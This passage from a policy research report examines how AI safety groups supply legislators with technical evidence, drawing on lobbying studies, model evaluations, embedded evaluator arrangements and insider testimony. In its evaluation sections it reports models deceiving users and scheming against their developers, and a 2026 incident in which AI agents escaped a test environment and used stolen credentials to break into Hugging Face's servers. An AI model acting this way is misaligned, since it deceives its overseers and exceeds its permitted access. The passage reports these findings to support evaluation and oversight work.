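| Each kind of information by itself | +1.29 | +0.59 |
| Public preferences and most other traits, but not technical information or media attention | – | +0.21 (not significant) |
| Both kinds and all other traits except media attention | +1.29 | −0.27 (borderline) |
| Everything | +1.03 | −0.43 |

The positive effect of technical information appears in every version of the model, but the negative effect of public preferences does not. When technical information is left out, groups that argue more from public support and fairness rate their influence higher. This is because the same groups tend to use both kinds of argument, and groups that argue a great deal feel influential. Among groups that use the same amount of technical information, those that talk more about public preferences rate their influence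 lower.

Holding media coverage constant may also hide a real benefit of citing public support, since citing it could win press coverage that in turn wins influence. Flöthe suggests that weaker groups cite public support because they lack expertise, in which case their weakness explains the low ratings. The safest reading is that information on public preferences adds little to technical information, not that it does harm.

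Self-ratings also call for caution. The same person rated the group's arguments and its impact, so a respondent with a high opinion of the group could inflate both answers, even though Flöthe argues that groups have little reason to boast in an anonymous survey. Flöthe also argues that any errors should affect both kinds of information equally, but it is flattering to report having often cited scientific evidence. Business groups rated their influence 0.84 points lower than citizen groups rated theirs, although meeting counts in Brussels would suggest the opposite. Ratings may depend on what a group had hoped to achieve.

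Flöthe repeated the analysis with preference attainment, which measures whether the outcome matches what a group asked for. The predicted chance of success was 40 percent for advocates who relied mostly on information about public preferences and 73 percent for those who relied mostly on technical information. These figures describe the extremes, and most groups use a mixture of the two. Flöthe also warns that the effect is significant only in the full model, which controls for a group's spending and the share of advocates on its side. A group can also get the outcome it asked for without having caused it.

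In this second analysis, advocates who wanted to change policy had less than half the odds of success of those who wanted to keep it the same, other things being equal. Most safety groups ask for new rules, so they start at a disadvantage. Public support for a group's position made success much more likely, but citing public preferences to policymakers did not.

The choice of proposals may explain part of this. Flöthe drew all 50 from questions in national opinion polls, so policymakers could already find out what voters thought. Information about public opinion may be worth more on the details of a frontier AI bill, which few pollsters have asked about. Contrary to Flöthe's expectations, the results did not show that information about public opinion was worth more when the public agreed with the group or the press was paying attention, or that technical information was worth more on regulatory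 questions.

Technical information takes money to produce. In a companion study of 383 advocates, Flöthe found that groups that spent more on lobbying supplied more technical information. Groups able to represent and mobilise members supplied more of both kinds of information, which suggests that having members can partly make up for a small budget.

Information also works better on sympathetic officials. Bernhagen, Duer and Marshall analysed more than 100 EU policy issues and found that lobbyists' information did more to close the gap between their position and the Commission's when the department in charge was friendly to them. Friendly relations alone did little to explain which lobbyists' positions the Commission ended up close to.

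### Contacts and expertise

Lobbyists may be valuable because they know legislators, regardless of their expertise in the subject. *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) tested this with US federal lobbying records from 1999 to 2008, which name about 37,000 lobbyists. The paper counted lobbyists as connected to a politician if they had donated to that politician's campaign, and as specialists if their filings concentrated on a few issues.

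When a member of Congress moved to a new committee, lobbyists connected to that member were more likely to take up the committee's subjects. The overlap in new subjects was 17 to 77 percent higher for connected pairs, depending on the controls, though Bertrand and colleagues found this pattern only where the lobbyist and politician shared a party. A lobbyist who follows a friendly legislator from health to defence, for example, is not selling expertise in either subject.

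Politicians did, however, seek expertise across party lines. On average, 17 percent of the non-specialist lobbyists connected to a politician came from the opposite party, and the share was about nine points higher among specialists. Theory predicts that a politician learns more from lobbyists with opposing biases, since each one's message limits how far the other can exaggerate. If politicians dealt with lobbyists only to trade favours, they would have no obvious reason to prefer specialists from the other side. But specialists from the opposite party made up only 7.6 percent of the lobbyists connected to an average politician, while non-specialists from the same party made up 59 percent.

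Clients paid more for connections than for expertise. Outside lobbying firms' fees per filing were 3 to 5 percent higher when someone on the team specialised in an issue the filing covered, and 8 to 10 percent higher when someone was connected to a politician who dealt with such an issue. On an average filing of $63,200, a connection was worth $5,000 to $6,300. When Bertrand and colleagues estimated how much each lobbyist added to the fees, specialists earned no premium. Lobbyists also earned more when their party was in power, with Republicans earning up to 30 percent more than Democrats while their party held Congress and the White House.

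When spending on an issue boomed, most of the new lobbyists were generalists. The same has probably happened in AI, where the number of lobbyists has grown faster than anyone could train specialists.

Lobbying fees reflect what clients find scarce, which may differ from what persuades a legislator. A company with its own engineers doesn't need to buy technical knowledge from a lobbying firm, so the firm can charge only for what the company lacks. The specialists in this study are people who lobby on few subjects, and many may have no technical training. Bertrand and colleagues think connected lobbyists make a client's information easier to accept because they bring credibility or an understanding of a politician's constituents. Like the company with engineers, safety groups tend to have people who know the subject but may lack people whom legislators' offices already trust.

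### What experiments with legislators add

In all of these studies, the groups that supply technical information may differ from other groups in ways the researchers could not observe. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing at random who receives the information.

Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, ran a randomized experiment inside a state legislature, and described the work to Grossmann (2022) in *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*. As an unpaid intern for the veterans' caucus of a southern state in 2015, Zelizer prepared briefings on 16 real bills and gave each of about 75 legislators four of the briefings, chosen at random. Each legislator received about a page of research and about 15 minutes of discussion covering the four bills.

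For every 20 legislators briefed, one more cosponsored a bill, meaning they publicly added their name to it. Zelizer reports this as a 60 percent rise above the baseline. If the two figures describe the same effect, about 8 in 100 legislators would have cosponsored without a briefing, and about 13 in 100 did with one. After a critical briefing, however, fewer legislators cosponsored the bill or voted for it.

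Zelizer repeated the experiment in 2016 and estimated that a briefing's effect on a legislator who shared an office with a briefed colleague was about 60 percent as large as the direct effect. The legislators' assistants sat in one room and talked all day. Christian Fong, another political scientist whom Grossmann interviewed, found that when a member of Congress joined a committee in mid-session, colleagues who often cosponsored that member's bills voted with the member about four more times over the session on the committee's subjects. A group that briefs one respected committee member may therefore reach several other offices it never visits.

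These conditions were easy because veterans' bills are popular and rarely divide the parties. Zelizer expects information to spread less on contested subjects, where legislators already know more. Gaining cosponsors also doesn't ensure that a bill becomes law. One of the bills would have given student military trainees a longer scholarship, which few legislators would oppose in public, but it failed because the state budget had no room for the roughly half a million dollars it might cost. A frontier AI bill also faces organised opponents.

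Influence also depends on who delivers the information. *Limits of Lobbying* reports four experiments in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018, in which a nonpartisan legislative staffer influenced legislators more than a passionate public advocate or professional lobbyists did. Zelizer was working for the legislators' own caucus, so the briefings probably had some of the staffer's credibility. A safety group promoting a bill should therefore expect less than one new cosponsor for every 20 briefings.

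In the experiment closest to AI safety lobbying, Schiff and Schiff worked with a non-partisan AI think tank in late 2021 to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. Each legislator received one of six messages at random, with an invitation to a webinar on AI. Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams through facial recognition or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others gave neutral expert information with a fact sheet. A control message contained only basic background on the think tank and a link to its website.

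Schiff and Schiff found that stories raised legislators' engagement by 30 percent over the control message, and that expert information worked about as well. They had expected technical expertise to matter more, given how often people in AI policy call for it. Messages about social and ethical effects did as well as messages about the economy and foreign competition among legislators of both parties.

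A 30 percent relative increase can come from few people. If 4 in 100 legislators had responded to the control message, about 5 in 100 would have responded to a story. Engagement meant clicking on the story or fact sheet, clicking to register for the webinar, or attending it. None of these is access, because no legislator or staff member had to meet anyone, and an assistant may have done the clicking. The control message also had fewer things to click on, which could account for part of the gap.

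The stories were about a wrongful arrest and a contest between countries, and no message described a catastrophe. The result shows that a concrete story can work about as well as a fact sheet, but not how legislators react to a warning about human extinction. The emails also went out a year before the release of ChatGPT, when an invitation to learn about AI had far less competition.

Legislators in states with large, well-staffed legislatures engaged much more than others, so a free webinar may mainly help offices that already have staff support. Legislators in states that had not yet passed an AI law also engaged more, which fits the finding that committees look for expertise before they have a bill.

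### Why the results differ

Whether publicity appears to help depends on the outcome measured. The Brussels survey links media campaigns to access. In Flöthe's survey, each extra step of media attention went with 0.91 more points of self-rated influence, nearly as much as for technical information. But when Flöthe measured success by whether the group got the outcome it wanted, media attention made no difference. Press coverage may help a group get a meeting and feel that it mattered without changing the decision. A safety group that judges its influence by its headlines and meetings could therefore overestimate it.

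The institution affects where officials get technical information more than whether they want it. Directors general in Brussels and House committees without a bill both need it, but the directors general met business groups far more readily than NGOs, while the committees turned to universities and think tanks as well as companies. One possible reason is that hearings are public, so a chair gains from a witness who looks independent, whereas few people notice whom a director general meets. If so, AI safety researchers should find it easier to testify at a hearing than to get a private meeting with the officials who draft the text, though the meeting may matter more for what the law says.

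Political information seems to bring access and influence through the people a group represents. Unions and membership associations receive more invitations once there is a bill, but arguments about public support did not help the advocates in Flöthe's survey. Kalla (2018), in *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, found in a field experiment that most state legislators do not care about learning public opinion. One possible explanation is that legislators pay much more attention to organised people who may react to a vote than to a group's account of what the public thinks. If so, a safety group with a dozen staff and no members would gain little from citing polls, and more from bringing a union or a professional body that supports the bill.

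The price clients pay for contacts is consistent with the effect of a one-page briefing. Before briefing anyone, Zelizer got consent from the state speaker's office and the caucus that took on the intern, so the study measured the effect of information once a legislator has agreed to listen. The clients that Bertrand and colleagues studied were probably paying in part for that agreement.

Together, the studies suggest that a safety group should offer technical information before a committee chair has settled on a bill, preferably through staff whom legislators already trust, and should return with membership organisations once there is a bill to support. None of these researchers followed a group through both stages, and only Schiff and Schiff studied AI, so this sequence is an inference from studies of veterans' benefits, smoking bans and half a century of hearings on other subjects.

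## Model tests and insider testimony as sources of technical information

Flöthe's survey linked technical information to lobbying success, but on AI the companies hold most of it. Transformer reports that many of the people who understand AI best work for the firms with the most at stake, and that those firms' briefings fill the gap in Congress's knowledge. Kosar told Transformer that legislators need a broker to help them understand "what they're not being told". In that role, safety advocates can offer two kinds of information that companies rarely volunteer about themselves: the results of model evaluations (structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves) run by outsiders, and testimony from people who have worked inside the companies.

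Campaign groups seldom test AI models themselves. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, measures how much work AI models can do without help and investigates incidents at AI companies. Apollo Research tests models for deception, including scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. The UK AI Security Institute does similar work inside the British government and is exempt from civil service pay limits so that it can compete for talent. A group such as ControlAI mostly gets its technical information from these bodies, and gets meetings with legislators by explaining it.

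### From a test result to a legislator's office

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to the model, and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵏ),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. With *k* set at 1 for illustration, such a model would succeed on 82 percent of half-hour tasks and 22 percent of eight-hour tasks.

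Few legislative staff will read the curve, so an advocate has to turn it into a sentence that fits in a letter, a hearing statement or the preamble to a bill, such as "this model can do two hours of a software engineer's work". That sentence leaves out that the model fails half the time, that the tasks are tidier than most real work, and that the margin of error ran from about one hour to four and a half. Test results can also be hard to compare. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, said in remarks covered by EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the software around a model, known as a harness, can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. She also said that evaluators' methods differ too much for their results to be compared easily. Staff who receive two conflicting numbers may have no way to choose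 between them.

The GPT-5 test was one of several that OpenAI arranged with outside organisations, on subjects including deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. No known evidence links METR's result to a particular legislator. The result was public and easy to quote, but that was evidently not enough to bring it before a committee.

It is easier to trace how Apollo's work on deception reached legislators. For Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, Apollo built a demonstration in which a model under pressure strategically deceived its users. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio cited the paper in a statement to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings on AI policy, according to Apollo Research (2024). Apollo's next major study, published in December 2024, found that several leading models would scheme when their instructions gave them a strong goal that conflicted with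 what their developers wanted. García Martínez used this study, a two-minute video from Apollo and an article in *The Times* to explain loss of control to British parliamentarians. Concrete examples helped with people who had been unimpressed by AI, such as a staff member who thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, has since spoken about misaligned AI in the US Senate.

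The third case began in July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. METR's staff read thousands of logs on laptops OpenAI supplied, as IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) describes, and published a detailed report on 26 August. On 15 September the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee held a briefing on loss-of-control incidents with METR, Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic.

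METR's briefing is good evidence of access, since the non-profit joined two of the leading developers in briefing a committee within three weeks of publishing its report. It is weaker evidence that the report led to the invitation, because the incident was already national news and the committee might have called METR anyway. Neither the briefing nor Hobbhahn's appearance has a documented effect on the text of a law.

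### What companies let outside assessors see and publish

METR could write about the Hugging Face incident only because OpenAI gave it access. Anyone can test a released model through its public interface, but Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests miss much of what matters. Some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Others depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model doesn't cover. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in arose so early in development that, in Apollo's view, no test of the finished model could have caught it.

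In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six METR staff had started work on these terms. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators would instead see the material and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. METR also published reviews of Anthropic that autumn under other terms.

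| Arrangement | What the assessors see | Who decides on publication | Redaction and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's account of misalignment risk (20 October) | Anthropic's internal risk report only | METR, subject to Anthropic's veto | Anthropic could redact any part |
| METR's assessment of how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research (5 November) | The private risk report and extensive other private data | METR | Anthropic could redact anything not already public; METR could disclose that it had |
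| METR's team inside Anthropic (announced 15 October) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | METR, with no veto for Anthropic | Anthropic can require redactions in set categories, and decides what falls in them |
| OpenAI's pilots (announced 16 November) | Material within a scope agreed with each assessor | The assessors | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

The categories at Anthropic include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

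OpenAI's pilots are shorter and narrower. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) agreed that the programme fell short of the pledge, but welcomed OpenAI's decision to admit credible assessors voluntarily.

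Formal rights were a poor guide to how much reached the public. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under the harshest terms in the table, yet Anthropic removed nothing. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) was subject to no stated veto, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The most likely reason is that Jurkovic and colleagues had read a single internal report, while the later team had seen much more that a competitor would want. Deeper access can therefore strengthen evaluators' evidence for a conclusion while reducing how much of it they can publish.

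Outsiders still learned something new from the conclusions. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and allowed that the true figure might be higher, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A legislator drafting a rule that applies above such a threshold would want to know that. No link from either METR report to a legislator has been documented, though both appeared only a month before this was written.

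Legislators who receive a verdict without its evidence have to trust the evaluator, and Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues against relying on that trust. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, considers companies' claims about losing control of AI too vague to verify, and argues that evaluators should produce and publish concrete evidence that outside scientists can judge. Publication also exposes evaluators who are too friendly to the company. Most congressional offices could not assess the evidence themselves, but they could ask a university researcher who had read it. In the terms of Rasmusen's model, publishing evidence makes a claim easier to check, while redacting it makes the claim harder to check.

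Critics doubt that METR is independent enough to be trusted in this way. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points to METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. But Anthropic does not pay METR, and METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to IT之家. Its money comes from individuals, charities and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. METR has also publicly contradicted Anthropic on the early-warning threshold. That is some evidence that its judgement is independent, but only a law or a government contract could stop Anthropic from revoking its access. Anthropic aims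 to produce a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators.

### What insiders can tell a committee

On 17 September 2024 a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing called "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives". The witnesses were Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and former employees William Saunders of OpenAI, Margaret Mitchell of Google and David Evan Harris of Meta. Saunders and Toner gave the senators information that no test of a released model could have uncovered. Saunders testified that for long periods OpenAI had security flaws that would have let hundreds of its engineers get around access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. Toner said the public badly underestimated how seriously the leading companies take the goal of building AI as capable as people.

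Insider witnesses are scarce because few people have worked on frontier models, and most of those who leave have reasons to keep quiet. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists exposed them.

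The same pressures make insiders who do speak more credible, because someone who gives up a fortune to issue a warning is more likely to believe it. When a parliamentarian suspects that AI companies exaggerate the danger to attract investors, García Martínez cites employees who gave up millions of dollars in equity. A warning is less convincing from someone who has a grievance or has joined a competitor or a campaign group. An insider's account of a specific flaw is more useful than their opinion about the future, because a committee can ask the company about the flaw.

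Insider knowledge also becomes outdated quickly. Saunders had left OpenAI seven months before the hearing, and the company released a new kind of model, o1, a few days before it. Sarah Wynn-Williams, who had left Facebook in 2017, told a Senate subcommittee in April 2025 that Meta's Llama models had helped the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Meta disputed the testimony, and her claim about DeepSeek could not have been based on events she saw inside the company. Embedded evaluators have more recent knowledge, but even METR's review of Anthropic appeared nearly four months after the date of the models it assessed.

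Former staff can help legislators in different ways, as two departures in 2026 show. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", as Digital Market Reports described in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. A general warning draws attention but is little help in drafting a bill. Someone who has written safety reports could tell a committee what a company leaves out of them, which is useful to legislators who want to make such reports compulsory.

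### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni, a co-author of Apollo's 2024 scheming study, had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing any material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.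 In the letter, the researchers also wrote that OpenAI's handling of the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, and they urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside monitors.

OpenAI has not published its investigation, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, since an employee can break a disclosure rule while doing honest safety work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) treats the case as a dispute over how staff may work with outside evaluators. The case's effect on what legislators learn depends less on who is right than on what other employees conclude from it. If they decide that a misjudged conversation with an evaluator could end their careers, they will say less, and evaluators will have less to tell legislators. OpenAI's protocols, published five weeks later, include a section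 on employees' discussions with assessors. Clear rules could reassure staff or narrow what they feel able to discuss.

### What whistleblower protection changes

Legal protection makes speaking out less risky, which should bring more people forward. It also makes their warnings weaker evidence of sincerity, because they risk less by speaking. Legislators should still gain overall, since a committee can question ten protected witnesses and compare their answers, but can do little with one unprotected witness whose claims nobody else will confirm.

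How much information reaches legislators depends on who the law protects and whom they may talk to. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. The law's special protection does not extend to an engineer who comes across a problem outside that work, and its list of recipients omits outside evaluators such as METR. It probably would not have covered the disclosures at issue in Korbak's case.

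The clearest link between insiders' testimony and legislation is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. The bill would protect people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations to regulators or members of Congress, and companies could not make staff sign those rights away. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee that heard Saunders, co-sponsored it. The hearing may have contributed to the bill, but in the summer of 2024 former OpenAI staff had also complained to the federal securities regulator about the company's agreements.

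### Scientific authority

Some of the most effective material that safety advocates use contains no technical information. The 2023 statement on extinction risk is a single sentence saying that reducing that risk "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no test results, probability estimate or proposal for a particular law. Its value comes from its signatories, who include the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, as well as Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

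According to García Martínez, an advocate who asserts in a meeting that AI could cause extinction has to prove it, and a policy adviser at a campaign group lacks the standing to do so convincingly. If the advocate instead hands over the statement's list of signatories, the parliamentarian can scan the names, and the conversation moves on to why these people are worried. The statement doesn't answer a legislator who then asks which models are dangerous or what a safety test should measure. Those questions require evidence of the kind METR and Apollo produce.

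The International AI Safety Report gives stronger backing, because its authors had to assess the research together before signing a summary. Bengio chaired the first edition, published in January 2025, and about 100 experts contributed. It reviews existing studies and adds no experiments. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, cited it at the Munich Security Conference the following month when he warned that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. García Martínez quoted the speech to parliamentarians as further evidence that the danger was real.

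Authority borrowed in this way can look broader than it is. Bengio signed the 2023 statement, chaired the international report and cited Apollo's deception test to the Senate's forum, so a legislator who has encountered all three may treat them as independent sources when they partly reflect one scientist's judgement. Kyle's warning added a minister's authority to the report but no evidence. Staff can guard against this by asking what a document's authors measured themselves, and an advocate who can answer with a test result has something to offer at the next meeting.

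## Bill drafting and expert staff for legislators

A model evaluation is of little use to a legislator whose staff have no time to turn it into an amendment. Lobbyists often do that work for them. Hall and Deardorff (2006) argue in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* that most lobbying consists of such help, including policy analysis, news of what other politicians intend to do, and staff work such as writing speeches. In their model, lobbyists look for legislators who already share their aims and make it easier for them to act, and rarely try to change a legislator's mind.

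### How the subsidy works

The model starts from a few facts about legislatures. To change a law, a legislator has to do more work than just voting. The office has limited hours and cares about several subjects, so time spent on one is lost to the others. A lobbyist works on very few subjects and knows them well.

The following numbers are invented. An office has 600 staff hours in a session for writing bills, and its member has two goals, AI safety and housing. A bill on either subject takes 120 hours, so the office can finish five. Its budget line, the set of combinations it can afford, is

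120 × *A* + 120 × *H* = 600,

where *A* is the number of AI bills and *H* the number of housing bills. This member cares more about housing and chooses one AI bill and four housing bills.

A safety group now offers to do 80 of the 120 hours on any AI bill. It will write the first draft, summarise the research and prepare answers to objections. The office still has to put in 40 hours, because only the member can introduce the bill and bargain with colleagues. The budget line becomes

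40 × *A* + 120 × *H* = 600.

The office can now produce the same output as before in 520 hours, which leaves 80 hours to spare. How it uses them depends on how willing the member is to trade progress on one goal for progress on the other.

| | Office hours per AI bill | AI bills | Housing bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 120 | 1 | 4 |
| Help, and the member moves some time to housing | 40 | 2 | 4, with 40 hours towards a fifth |
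| Help, and the member divides the office's time as before | 40 | 3 | 4 |
| Help, and the member moves time to AI | 40 | 6 | 3 |

The group gets more AI bills in every case without changing any of the member's opinions. Hall and Deardorff compare the help to a matching grant, because the member receives it only by putting in hours too. They think most lobbying works this way.

A group can also hand over finished work with no such condition, for example a speech on AI that the member was going to give anyway, but much of the time this saves can go to other issues. If the speech saves 80 hours, a member who spends a fifth of the office's time on AI will put only 16 of them into further AI work and the other 64 into housing, while a member who spends four-fifths of the time on AI will put 64 into further AI work.

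### Why help goes to allies

Because of this leak, lobbyists have reason to help their strongest allies most. An opponent would not spend even 40 hours on the bill, and an undecided member might waste the group's work. Among equally keen allies, lobbyists should prefer committee chairs and party leaders, who can get further with the same effort because they control the agenda. Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to try persuasion mainly when a public vote is coming, the result is in doubt and a legislator has no strong view.

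In Bouwen's theory, officials give access in return for information. In the subsidy model, legislators have no reason to ask for anything in return, because the meeting helps them do something they already wanted to do. They will often request it themselves. A small group with no voters or campaign money can therefore get regular access, but only to legislators who agree with it. A safety group that meets often with legislators may not have changed anyone's mind. It may still have influence, which would show in how hard its allies work on AI and hardly at all in how they vote.

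Agreement also reduces the problem of lying, since a lobbyist gains little by misleading someone who wants the same result, but two people can want safer AI and still disagree about what a bill should require. In *You (Probably) Don't Know How Pressure Politics Work*, Hillier argues that legislators adopt an ally's technical material wholesale, without checking it. Hillier expects some AI bills to echo material from Build American AI, an industry-side group, and others to echo material from Americans for Responsible Innovation. Hillier probably overstates how trusting offices are, since an ally who shares their goal can still make a drafting mistake that sinks the bill. But an office without an AI specialist might not find the mistake even if it looked.

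### A test on clean air rules

Hall and Miler (2008), in *What Happens After the Alarm?*, tested the model on the 1997 fight over stricter limits on smog and soot, which the US Environmental Protection Agency had proposed in late 1996. They asked 15 lobbyists, six for the rule and nine against, how often they had contacted each of the 51 members of the House Commerce Committee. They then counted the arguments each member made about the rule in five hearings and in letters to the agency. The health and environmental groups had privately rated the members' likely support more than a month before lobbying began, so the lobbying could not have affected the ratings.

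Both sides concentrated on their allies. The health and environmental groups contacted allies more than twice as often as undecided members and over four times as often as opponents. Industry reportedly spent more than $40 million on the issue and could have afforded to approach everyone, but it favoured allies over undecided members by more than three to one and over opponents by almost six to one.

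Allies who were lobbied more also made more arguments. Hall and Miler estimate that a sympathetic member made about one argument for the rule with no contact from the health groups and almost four after 30 contacts. Among industry's allies, 30 contacts raised the number from about 2.5 to four, and 80 contacts added ten arguments. Lobbying undecided members or opponents had no detectable effect. In interviews, lobbyists described "panic calls" from young staff who needed questions for a hearing that was about to start.

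Lobbyists may have gone to members who were going to be active anyway. Hall and Miler checked for this statistically and found no sign of it, though 51 members are too few for a strong test. The contact figures also depend on the lobbyists' memories. The study supports the claim that a poorly funded group can get its allies to do more. However, industry had about twice as many contacts in total and reached 30 or more with nine members, while the health groups exceeded that level with only one. More arguments in a hearing also do not necessarily change a rule. President Clinton approved the limits in June 1997 despite industry's advantage.

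### Bill sponsorship in California

In Congress, a bill's sponsor is the member who introduces it. In California, the word can also mean an outside group that writes a bill and finds a legislator to carry it. *Groups as Lawmakers* (Kroeger 2022) uses the state legislature's bill analyses to count these sponsors between 1993 and 2014. Outside groups sponsored 40 percent of the bills introduced and over 60 percent of those that became law, so a bill with an outside sponsor was more than twice as likely to become law as one without.

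Some of that gap must come from selection, because a group has good reason to sponsor bills it expects to pass. Kroeger compared bills that were similar in several measured respects and still found that sponsored ones did better, but such a comparison can't account for a lobbyist's private judgement of a bill's chances. Legislators also relied less on group bills as they gained experience. This fits the subsidy model, since new members have the most to gain from someone else's expertise.

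After a bill is written, its sponsors often draft the talking points, lead the testimony at hearings and work for its passage, according to KQED's *For California's Powerful, Following the Law Often Means Writing It Yourself*. KQED's *Bills Sponsored in Sacramento by Outside Groups Usually Become Law* found that 116 legislators, all but four, carried at least one sponsored bill in 2013 and 2014. The chief of staff to Ed Chau, who carried 14, described sponsors as groups that "share similar priorities" with the legislator, which is close to Hall and Deardorff's definition of an ally.

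Safety advocates used this system for both of Senator Scott Wiener's frontier AI bills, SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) and SB 53 (enacted in 2025). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) lists the first bill's sponsors as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice (now Encode) and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group concerned with how widely AI's benefits are shared.

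Wiener seems to have been an ally before any of SB 1047's sponsors offered help. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a supporter's account that relies partly on anonymous sources, traces his interest to discussion evenings on AI in San Francisco and a conversation about AI risk with an acquaintance of the writer. His interest then helped to create one of the sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* quotes Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety, as saying that the centre set up the fund after "lots of inquiries from policymakers", including Wiener. Access followed agreement, as Hall and Deardorff would expect, but Wiener agreed because people had explained the risk to him and he was willing to listen. The subsidy model takes a legislator's aims as given, so it does not explain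 this first step, which safety advocates cannot skip because their subject is new to most legislators.

The sponsors brought different things:

- The Center for AI Safety's contribution was probably technical. The bill had to define which models it covered by the computing power used in training, and which capabilities counted as hazardous. Pirate Wires, a hostile source, writes that the centre drafted the bill "in all but name". The committee's analysis doesn't record who wrote which clause, but writing the bill is what a California sponsor ordinarily does.
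- Economic Security California Action's idea was CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, according to Astral Codex Ten, which describes the bill as a merger of two wish lists.
- Encode Justice recruited more than 100 members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to support the bill, according to the policy analyst Dean Ball, who opposed it.

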